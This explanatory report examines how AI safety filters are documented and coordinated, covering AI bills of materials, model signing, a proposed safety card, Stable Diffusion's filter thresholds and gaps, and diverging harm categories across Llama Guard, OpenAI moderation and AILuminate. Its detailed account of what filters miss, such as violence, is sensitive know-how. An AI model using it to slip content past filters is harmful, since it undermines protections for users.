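The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Ecma International made CycloneDX 1.7 a formal standard in December 2025, as *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). The sample record in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards*, for an invented text-to-speech model, lists the parent model under "ancestors", with a version number and a link to the parent's own record. If publishers filled in this field, a builder could automatically trace a fine-tuned model back through its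 predecessors.

Safeguards fit less well into these records. The sample record lists fake audio as a risk and gives limited access and watermarking as the "mitigation strategy". A developer could describe a filter there, but only as free text, which a program can't easily compare with the filter's settings. SPDX's *AI* profile has two conformance rules, both about licences, so a record can comply without mentioning a safeguard. SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment* field records a risk category from an EU method for general product safety, but doesn't describe what a filter blocks.

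In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary set of minimum elements for AI bills of materials. They cover much of what was missing in the Stable Diffusion case, including version numbers, dates, checksums of model files, the models a model descends from and links to known vulnerabilities. They also cover a link to the producer's security.txt, a file on a company's website that lists where to report security problems. The guidance gives "input/output filters" as an example of a security control but has no element for what the filters check, so a producer could probably satisfy it by stating only that the model has an output filter.

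The working group warns that a bill of materials isn't enough without other security tools. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*, the minimum elements that several countries' agencies published in July 2026 also cover AI software.

Few developers use these records so far. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes this to low awareness, immature tools, the manual work of keeping records current, and formats that are sometimes incompatible. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, tested what would happen if a program wrote the records. They generated one for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, using a tool from OWASP:

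| Information in the generated record | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| A description with more than placeholder text | 0.2% |

The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were meaningful, so a check that only counted filled-in fields would have passed almost all of them. Safety information was also much more common when publishers documented other things, appearing for 29% of models with a licence, a dataset and a research paper on record, and for about 1% of models with none of these.

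The tool may have caused some of the gaps. None of the 97,940 records states an intended use, although that is a standard section of a model card, so the tool probably fails to find this information or doesn't look for it. A generated record will also repeat any mistake in the model card it draws on. Erfan and colleagues measured whether information was present but did not check it against the models.

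### Signed models and cards

A checksum shows that two files are identical, and a digital signature also shows who published them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which a signed list contains the checksum of every file in a release. A team could include the model card and the filter's master file in that list, so that any later change to either would make the signature check fail.

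NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Signing can spread quickly once it is easy. Sigstore, which lets programmers sign software with an existing Google or GitHub account, recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its 2021 release, according to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025).

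Checking the signatures is less common. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that companies running downloaded signed models on their servers still have to set up this check themselves. NVIDIA's software for running models compares checksums automatically, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* gives separate steps for checking the signature. A valid signature also doesn't make a model card true or complete. If CompVis had signed its filter's card, readers could have confirmed who published it, but they would still have found the same empty fields.

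Many people also run a compressed copy that the signature doesn't cover. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether an outsider could confirm that such a copy came from the signed original by repeating the compression and getting an identical file. They examined 198 of the most popular repositories of GGUF files, a common format for compressed models, and none recorded enough information to do this. The main gap was the build environment, including the compiler and its settings, because the GGUF format has no field for it.

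Compressed model files are hard to reproduce largely because their documentation is incomplete. The published information for four repositories of Qwen models was not enough to reproduce any of the 4-bit files. After researchers worked out two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. In ordinary software, after a decade of work, volunteers and companies can rebuild over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, with identical results.

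An exact rebuild proves where a compressed model came from, but the model may not refuse everything the original refused, because compression can change refusals even when nobody has tampered with the model. The publisher of a compressed copy therefore still needs to test it.

### The safety card proposal

Chae and colleagues propose a safety card for open-weight models that focuses on this kind of information. It starts with heritage, meaning the model's parents and any other models whose answers or judgements shaped it. For example, the publisher of Sushi-Coder would have to say whether Claude's answers had influenced the model's refusals. The card then covers where the safety training came from, including whether people or another AI system gave the feedback and whether anyone checked the AI's judgements.

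In the third part, the developer reports how the model responded to several kinds of harmful request in testing, with the number of test requests, the evaluator and the date. The template's sample answer is "refuses 95% of direct requests", which a reader could check. Other fields cover known failures, untested areas, a contact and the next review date. The developer also has to state whether the card, the use policy and the licence agree. To complete that field honestly for Qwen, Alibaba would have had to notice that its licence and usage policy conflict.

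The card also includes rules to keep documentation from becoming outdated. Anyone who publishes a derivative may refer to the parent's card but may not copy it word for word, and must repeat the safety tests after significant changes.

The template is weaker on filters. It gives them one row, "post-hoc filtering", with a choice between "rule-based" and "prompt-based". Stable Diffusion's developers could have ticked "rule-based" without saying that their filter ignored violence, although they might have mentioned that under known limitations.

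Chae and colleagues respond to several objections, including cost. Critics of compulsory disclosure argue that privacy notices and nutrition labels are expensive and often fail to inform people. Chae and colleagues reply that those are for consumers, while model cards are for technically capable developers, and that poor voluntary documentation may lead to stricter laws. Their reply explains why readers might benefit, but not how a hobbyist would find time to fill in the card. The researchers accept that too many questions can defeat the purpose. Their template has several pages of tables and tick boxes, so a small project would probably need a shorter version.

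Another objection is that developers will report selectively. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this but think selective reporting is harder to sustain when the card has to agree with the use policy and the licence. That is a weak safeguard, because one company may write all three. Chae and colleagues also suggest outside audits, checks by hosting platforms and tests by the community, which would protect much better if someone paid for them.

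A related concern is safetywashing, or creating an appearance of safety without the substance. A company could run an easy test, report a refusal rate of 99% and tick every box. Chae and colleagues reply that disclosure should focus on real safety outcomes, and that they designed the template to do so. Specific figures help because somebody can disprove them, but a true figure from an easy test would still mislead readers unless the company also published the test.

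The card remains a proposal. Chae and colleagues leave signed cards to future work and say it is still an open question whether better documentation reduces misuse.

### A short record for Stable Diffusion's filter

A useful record for a simple filter can be much shorter than the safety card. This one covers the filter released with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The developers could have filled in most of it on release day, but not the known errors, which people found later.

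| Field | Entry | Earlier problem it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Weights of 20 August 2022 | None known, since the weights had not changed by November 2025 |
| Source | CompVis' stable-diffusion-safety-checker, with checksums for the weights and the word list | LAION's unlinked list, and possible confusion with LAION's own classifier |
| Encoder | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14: the image encoder for pictures, the text encoder for stored phrases | The model card's claim that the comparison happens in the text model |
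| Entries | 17 blocking concepts and 3 special care concepts, with the wording in a linked file | LAION's two extra concepts and the three wrong guesses |
| Thresholds | Blocking: nine at 0.19, five at 0.21, and one each at 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22. Special care: 0.19, 0.20 and 0.22. All are cosine similarities | The model card's "class probability" |
| Special rule | A match with any special care concept adds 0.01 to all 17 blocking scores but never blocks a picture by itself | The reversed pseudocode |
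| Coverage | Nudity and sexual content only. No check for violence, gore, self-harm, hate symbols, drugs or real people | The belief that the filter blocks gore |
| Known errors | Blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit. Blocks some abstract art. Error rate in everyday use unknown | Suspicion that someone had chosen to block a politician |
| Contact | A named maintainer and a date for the next review | The unanswered question about what the filter detects |

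The coverage field would probably have helped builders most, and it takes only two sentences to write. The thresholds matter to fewer people, but a script can fill them in without extra work.

A fork could drop the filter but keep the whole record in its model card, accurately describing a filter that no longer runs. To detect this, a builder has to test the finished application and check whether a picture that should exceed a threshold comes back black. The same test would catch the copy of the filter that gives a yes or no but leaves the picture unchanged.

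A record also can't list errors that nobody has found, and its author can misread the code. Whoever reversed the special care rule in the pseudocode could have made the same mistake in the record. It is therefore safer to generate the entries and thresholds by script, test the special care rule, and have people write only the coverage, known errors and contact.

### Evidence that these practices reduce errors

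The best evidence comes from ordinary software, where researchers have studied the comments programmers write in their code. In *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing*, Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-3.5 to look for outdated comments in Apache's open-source projects. Changes that left a comment inconsistent with the code were about 1.5 times as likely as consistent changes to lead to a new bug. The effect was strongest in the first week and weaker over two weeks.

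Outdated comments may cause bugs by misleading the next programmer, which would support keeping documentation current. But a programmer in a hurry may also forget to update the comment and write worse code, in which case correcting the comment would not prevent the bug. The study can't fully separate these explanations, and GPT-3.5 will have misjudged some of the comments.

In an older study that Radmanesh and colleagues review, Tan and colleagues found 60 mismatches between comments and code in Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache. The code was wrong in 33 of them and the comment in the other 27. Comparing a filter with its documentation could therefore expose faults in the filter as well. For example, the comment about the adjustable starting value in Stable Diffusion's filter describes sensible behaviour that the code doesn't deliver for pictures of children.

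Fluri and colleagues found that in three open-source programs, 97% of comment changes were made in the same revision as the code change. Programmers evidently rarely go back to update a comment. A model card is even easier to forget, because it often sits in a different repository from the code. This supports requiring developers to change the card and the filter together.

There is no comparable evidence for AI safeguards. Researchers have counted missing fields and files that nobody can reproduce, but they have not compared error rates between teams that adopt these practices and teams that don't. This gap hardly matters for simple mismatches, because a test for matching counts will catch five phrases for three embeddings every time. Written warnings are much less certain to work, because builders may not read that the filter ignores violence, or may read it and not add a second filter.

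## What could coordinate safety work across developers?

A careful team can keep its own filter and model card consistent. But its customers often combine one company's model with another's filter, then check the result with a third party's benchmark, a standard set of test questions. If the three developers use the same words for different things, accurate documentation for each part can still mislead whoever combines them.

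### Scores and labels that do not match

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and records what their scores measure. Several report a "safety score", but these scores can't be compared with each other because they measure different things. NESSiE's measures whether a model withholds information it has no permission to reveal, CASTLE's covers safety tailored to the individual user, and MedSafetyBench's covers medical requests.

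Refusal rates are even easier to misread. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, which is good, and 30% of harmless ones, which is bad, either figure could be reported as its refusal rate, depending on which requests the benchmark contains. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect safe score on NESSiE, so the benchmark also has a joint score, which requires the model to give users information they are allowed to have as well.

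Solanke did not count how many of the benchmarks measure different things under the same name, so the paper shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Solanke did find that 137 of the 195 benchmarks have GitHub repositories the paper classes as stale.

Classifications of safeguards don't match either. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures, including duplicates, from 13 frameworks for reducing AI risk. They found that the frameworks use terms such as "red teaming" for different activities carried out by different people. Their scheme sorts nearly all the measures into 23 groups. An output filter belongs under content safety controls, its description under system documentation, and a check that the two agree would presumably come under testing and auditing. If a company divided its teams this way, all three could do their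 jobs without anyone comparing the filter with its description.

Open safety tools have similar problems. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a November 2024 meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists, organised by Mozilla and Columbia University. The participants found that many tools duplicate each other, often don't work together and are hard for developers to navigate. Because there is no standard set of harm categories, a developer who wants to train a filter on several datasets may have to relabel the examples, which can be costly. Some participants work for organisations that build open tools, so they had an interest in finding that such tools need support, but other evidence supports their findings.

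*Opir* (2026) describes filters that range from the six categories of Meta's first Llama Guard to Opir's own 996 labels. *Lost in Localization* (2025) could compare existing filters only after translating their categories into its own. Its table shows a self-harm category for Microsoft's Azure filter but none for Amazon's Bedrock filter. A builder who moved from Azure to Bedrock could lose that protection without changing anything else.

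### Three definitions of sexual content

Sexual content is a useful category to compare because nearly every filter has one, and because it was the only thing Stable Diffusion's filter checked for. Llama Guard 4 is a downloadable filter whose categories Meta defines in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. OpenAI offers developers a free hosted filter and defines its categories in the documentation. AILuminate, a benchmark for chatbots, has written definitions that its testers use to judge answers. Read literally, the three differ on ordinary cases:

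| Content | OpenAI's filter | Llama Guard 4 | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nude adult in a picture that is not meant to arouse | Allowed | Not allowed | Not tested |
| Sex education | Exempt by name | No exemption stated | Allowed if clinical |
| Erotic chat with the user | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| An advertisement for sexual services | Not allowed | Not mentioned in this category | Not mentioned in this category |

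A museum that wanted help captioning its paintings might find OpenAI's definition suitable and Meta's unusable. If both products listed only "sexual content" on their model cards, the museum would have no way to choose between them.

The written definitions are also only a rough guide to what a filter does. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier never sees the policy, but learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled according to it. The definition therefore describes the labellers' instructions, and the classifier may have learned something slightly different. Llama Guard takes the definitions as part of its input, and a builder can replace Meta's wording, so two products that run Llama Guard 4 can have different deployed lists.

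The meaning of a category's scores can change even if its name and definition stay fixed. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its filter and warns developers that they may need to recalibrate rules based on its scores. Some of the filter's categories, including hate, work only on text, so an image sent without text scores 0 for them. The documentation explains this, but a developer who sees only the 0 could easily think the image had been checked and passed.

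### How one shared list became several

MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has attempted to create a common list of hazards. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) sets out 13 categories. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta adopted them for Llama Guard 3 and added one for the abuse of tools that run code. The model card for Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA reproduces, lists the same 14.

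MLCommons then reduced its list to 12 for AILuminate and moved elections into a category called "specialized advice". Llama Guard still has a separate category for elections. Mozilla.ai offers developers a common way to call different filters. Its page *Llama Guard* attributes all 14 of Meta's categories to MLCommons, although MLCommons never had a category for code tools. Mozilla.ai's page *OpenAI Moderation* lists 13 quite different categories for OpenAI's filter. Developers can easily swap one filter for the other with the common software, but they still have to work out what the swap changes.

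The definitions have diverged along with the numbers. AILuminate's rules allow a chatbot to give medical advice if it adds a disclaimer and suggests seeing a professional, but Meta's definition for Llama Guard 4 rules out specialised medical advice altogether. An answer that meets AILuminate's conditions could therefore pass the benchmark and still trigger the filter, even though both use the same name for the category and Meta credits MLCommons for it.

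Smaller projects change the list further. The filter in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges MLCommons' categories because some had too little training data. Its "sexual content" category covers legal pornography, sexual crimes and child sexual abuse material, which always gets the highest severity rating. The category alone doesn't show whether content is pornography or a description of a crime. The paper publishes its full mapping, which it fairly calls "lossy but consistent", so its changes are easier to trace than most of the others.

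Converting labels from one set of categories to another can also change what they mean. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, converted several older datasets to MLCommons' categories. It put one dataset's label for race under hate, but its label for sexual orientation under sexual content, alongside erotic material. Meta lists sexual orientation among the characteristics its hate category protects. Depending on what the original label covered, an insult aimed at gay people could count as hate in Llama Guard and as sexual content in the benchmark.

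### Why the differences persist

MLCommons controls its own list of hazard categories but not the copies that others make. When it reduced the list from 13 categories to 12, no one was required to update Llama Guard, Mozilla.ai's page or anything else built on the earlier version. Stable Diffusion's concept list had the same problem on a smaller scale, with copies in several places and no one responsible for all of them.

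Individual companies also have little financial incentive to keep shared parts consistent. Suppose a table that translates between popular filters costs 10 a year to maintain and saves each of 20 companies 2. Together they would save 40, but a company that did the work alone would spend 10 to save 2. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, makes this argument about preparation for AI emergencies, where the benefits are spread widely and the costs fall on whoever acts. It applies equally to routine maintenance. Funding for such work has also been short. According to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*, online platforms began laying off large numbers of safety staff in 2023.

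Competition gives companies another reason to hold back. Mengesha points out that vague commitments preserve a company's bargaining power with regulators and competitors, while precise ones reduce its freedom to change course. Publishing a precise description of a filter has the same drawback. But when Discord gave away one of its safety tools, an executive quoted in Columbia SIPA's *ROOST Announces Coop and Osprey* said such tools "shouldn't be a competitive advantage". Still, giving away a tool is easier than publishing the rules a company applies with it.

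Some of the differences are deliberate, because people disagree about what is harmful. François and colleagues compare the problem to car safety. A standard can protect just the driver, or also the passengers, or also pedestrians, and a bigger car may be safer for the people inside it but more dangerous for everyone else. Better coordination can only make such choices visible, not settle the disagreement behind them.

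### ROOST and shared tools

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord set up in February 2025. It started with $28 million and has since released two main tools. Osprey, which Discord donated, lets a platform write rules and apply them to activity on its service in real time. Coop organises the work of human reviewers, including reporting child abuse material to the authorities.

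Both tools are in use. ROOST says Osprey processes more than 50 million events a day at organisations such as the social network Bluesky. In ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, one company that uses Coop estimates that it cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%. Discord's *How ROOST Is Advancing Online Safety* says the platforms involved have more than 360 million users. These figures come from ROOST and its supporters, and the last one counts everyone on the platforms, whether or not the tools affected them.

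Osprey and Coop deal mainly with what people post online. The part of ROOST closest to the problem of AI filters is its Model Community, a collection of open safety models from OpenAI, Mistral, Roblox and others. Unlike a traditional classifier, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy from the developer along with the content to check, and classifies whether the content breaks that policy.

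This design removes one of the main causes of mismatched lists, because a developer can publish the same policy file that the filter reads. It also makes comparisons easier. *Lost in Localization* could give gpt-oss-safeguard the paper's own categories, so it didn't have to translate the model's.

The filter can still misapply its policy, so a developer would need to test it and publish the error rates. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than this method. The method also needs a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, a similar internal system and related safety checks used as much as 16% of the total computing power. That much computation for every picture would probably be impractical for a free image generator that runs on a home computer.

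The design also doesn't require anyone to publish the policy. In March 2026, OpenAI released policies for protecting teenagers through ROOST, covering areas such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges. According to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), these don't reflect the full extent of its internal policies. Developers who start from them know exactly which policy their own filter uses, but they still don't know the policies behind OpenAI's filters.

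A shared format for describing filters would help more directly. ROOST's plans for the second half of 2026 include Pigeon, a layer meant to standardise safety model specifications so that developers can swap one model for another. ROOST has not yet agreed on the approach. Pigeon could document filters the way bills of materials document software components, provided the specification includes what each filter covers and leaves out. A specification that covers only how to send a request and read the response would be about as useful as Mozilla.ai's common interface.

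### MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum

MLCommons has produced the closest thing to a common vocabulary. Meta and several research groups build on its categories, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares frontier models by their ratings on MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark. Several of those models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, version 1.1 has over 24,000 test prompts per language, half of them private so that developers can't prepare for them.

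The benchmark rates a chatbot's answers regardless of which safeguards produced them, so a company could earn a good rating with a filter it has never described. It also covers only chatbots, and only single exchanges in English and French, so it could not have tested Stable Diffusion. It helps documentation mainly by giving developers definitions to cite. A developer could write "Blocks sexual content as AILuminate 1.1 defines it, and also non-erotic nudity," which is short and which a reader could check. The version number matters because the list has changed since 2024.

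Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum has published reports on how its members test models and reduce risks. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, which could let one company warn another about a flaw in both their systems. But the shared information is confidential, and the small groups that build on members' models are not part of the exchange. The Forum also concentrates on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, so members are unlikely to discuss what an ordinary nudity filter covers.

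### A registry of plans

Mengesha proposes a different kind of shared institution, a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write descriptions of possible emergencies, such as AI agents assisting crimes on a large scale. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. The public authority that runs the registry would then compare the plans for gaps and overlaps and suggest changes. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios.

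The plans would have a standard form and a date, so nobody could quietly rewrite them after an emergency. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with easier access to public computing power or government contracts. A company might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own conditions were met. Other fields have comparable arrangements, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard scale for nuclear incidents, which spares countries from having to negotiate the meaning of "serious" during one.

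The proposal is about emergencies and doesn't cover filter lists, but the same procedure would suit a flaw in a shared component. One scenario might be that researchers find a widely used image encoder makes filters block harmless pictures of a public figure. Each maintainer would state in advance who receives the report, how soon they would test their own filter and where they would publish the result. Stable Diffusion's developers received such a report and left their filter unchanged. If they had filed a plan, their inaction would at least have broken a commitment.

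Nobody has tried the registry. Companies could file vague plans, as they now write vague model cards. Mengesha accepts that access to the filings might have to be restricted. The registry would also need a public authority with enough expert staff to notice a bad plan.

### What the rules require

Laws could apply to developers who have no interest in voluntary schemes. As of December 2026, the main rules and commitments concern large models and severe risks, and none clearly requires a developer to publish what a filter checks.

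The European Union's AI Act has the broadest documentation requirements. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act's annexes list the required details, including the model's architecture, licence and acceptable use policy, and how the developer filtered the training data. The annexes don't mention filters on a running model's input or output.

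The requirement to give businesses information that provides a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations" might still cover such filters. A lawyer could argue that a business can't understand Stable Diffusion's limitations without knowing that its filter ignores violence. An opponent could reply that the filter is a separate program, not part of the model.

The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act includes a Model Documentation Form, which puts these details into standard fields and marks who should receive each one. Companies that sign the code agree to keep the form current and to store earlier versions for ten years, which would help an investigator see what a company had claimed on a certain date. But the form has no field for a safety filter, and companies don't have to make it public.

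The Act exempts many open models from the two main documentation duties. A model qualifies if it has a free and open-source licence and its developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. The reasoning is that people can inspect what is public, but the concepts in Stable Diffusion's filter are public and still unreadable. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of those models must also assess and reduce severe risks, and under the code they describe their safeguards to the EU's AI Office.

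A release like Stable Diffusion would probably fall outside the Act's documentation duties even without the exemption. The European Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ operations as a rough lower limit for a general-purpose model. The generator's model card reports 150,000 hours of training on A100 chips. At about 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a realistic speed for that chip, the total is:

150,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5 × 10²²

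That is about half the EU's lower limit and about 1/2,000 of the 10²⁶ operations at which California's law begins to apply.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers above the threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (roughly, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage). That framework would include a description of any filter for biological weapons, at least in outline, but not of a filter for nudity.

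Unlike the other rules, SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, with an exception for honest and reasonable mistakes. Of these rules, it comes closest to requiring developers to describe their safeguards accurately. A company may leave out details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but where it can, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. Chae and colleagues point out that safety disclosure rules in the EU and California depend mainly on the computing power used to train a model. Models trained with less usually fall outside the rules, although the European Commission can decide that such a model poses systemic risk, partly based on how many people use it.

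The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from 2026. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor with access to a company's systems could compare the deployed safeguards with the published description. Outside readers of a model card cannot do this for a hosted model. Whether the auditors will make this comparison depends on standards that have not yet been published.

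| Rule or commitment | Must a developer disclose that a filter exists? | Must it disclose what the filter checks? | Would it cover a release like Stable Diffusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Not explicitly | No | Probably not |
| EU AI Act and code, systemic-risk models | Yes, to regulators, if it reduces a severe risk | In general terms | Very unlikely |
| California's SB 53 | In outline, for catastrophic risks | No | No |
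| White House Accord | Unknown until the standards appear | Unknown until the standards appear | No |

The gap is widest for small open releases, which may still have millions of users. Hugging Face could probably do more about it than any of these rules, because it hosts small projects as well as large ones. A required field in its model card template for "filters included, and what they do not cover" would reach developers who will never train a model with 10²⁵ operations. Some would fill it in badly, but the template currently has no such field.

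### The case against one shared list

If every developer used the same filter list, a builder would have to learn only one, but an error in the list would affect everyone. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their errors are independent. A harmful request that has to pass both gets through 1% of the time. If both filters use the same list and the same encoder, they miss the same requests, and 10% still get through.

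Real filters already share parts. NVIDIA built its first Aegis filter by training Meta's Llama Guard further, as *Opir* notes, so a blind spot in Llama Guard could have carried over. MLCommons' early benchmark used Llama Guard to judge whether a chatbot's answers were safe. If the chatbot also used Llama Guard as its filter, any harmful answer the filter missed could also have counted as safe in the test. MLCommons has since switched to a group of different models that judge together, and it keeps their identities secret so that nobody can use them as a filter and get a perfect score without being perfectly safe.

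The other main argument is that norms differ between countries, so a list that suits one may block ordinary speech in another and miss its insults. *Lost in Localization* tests filters on the mix of languages people use in Singapore, and *SalamahBench* tests Arabic dialects. Solanke found that 165 of the 195 safety benchmarks were only in English, and ROOST acknowledges that many safety tools assume a North American user. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that filters with fixed categories block too much in some products and too little in others, and become outdated as norms and laws change.

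ROOST shares tools and leaves each organisation in control of its own policies, as Khan (2025) notes in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*. Mistral took the same position when it contributed its Shieldstral filter. Ponak writes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that such tools should be "governed by your policy". This division seems better for most kinds of content, as long as each organisation describes its policy in a common format. Two schools could then block different things, and a parent could see the difference. Without a common format, this approach would lead to more private lists and more chances for the published list to be wrong.

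For some content, a shared list is clearly worth the risk. Platforms detect known images of child sexual abuse by comparing files with shared databases of hashes, and there is little disagreement about what belongs in them. A wrong entry can still spread to every platform that uses the database. ROOST plans to let organisations that use Coop record which database each false match came from, so that reviewers know which list to correct.
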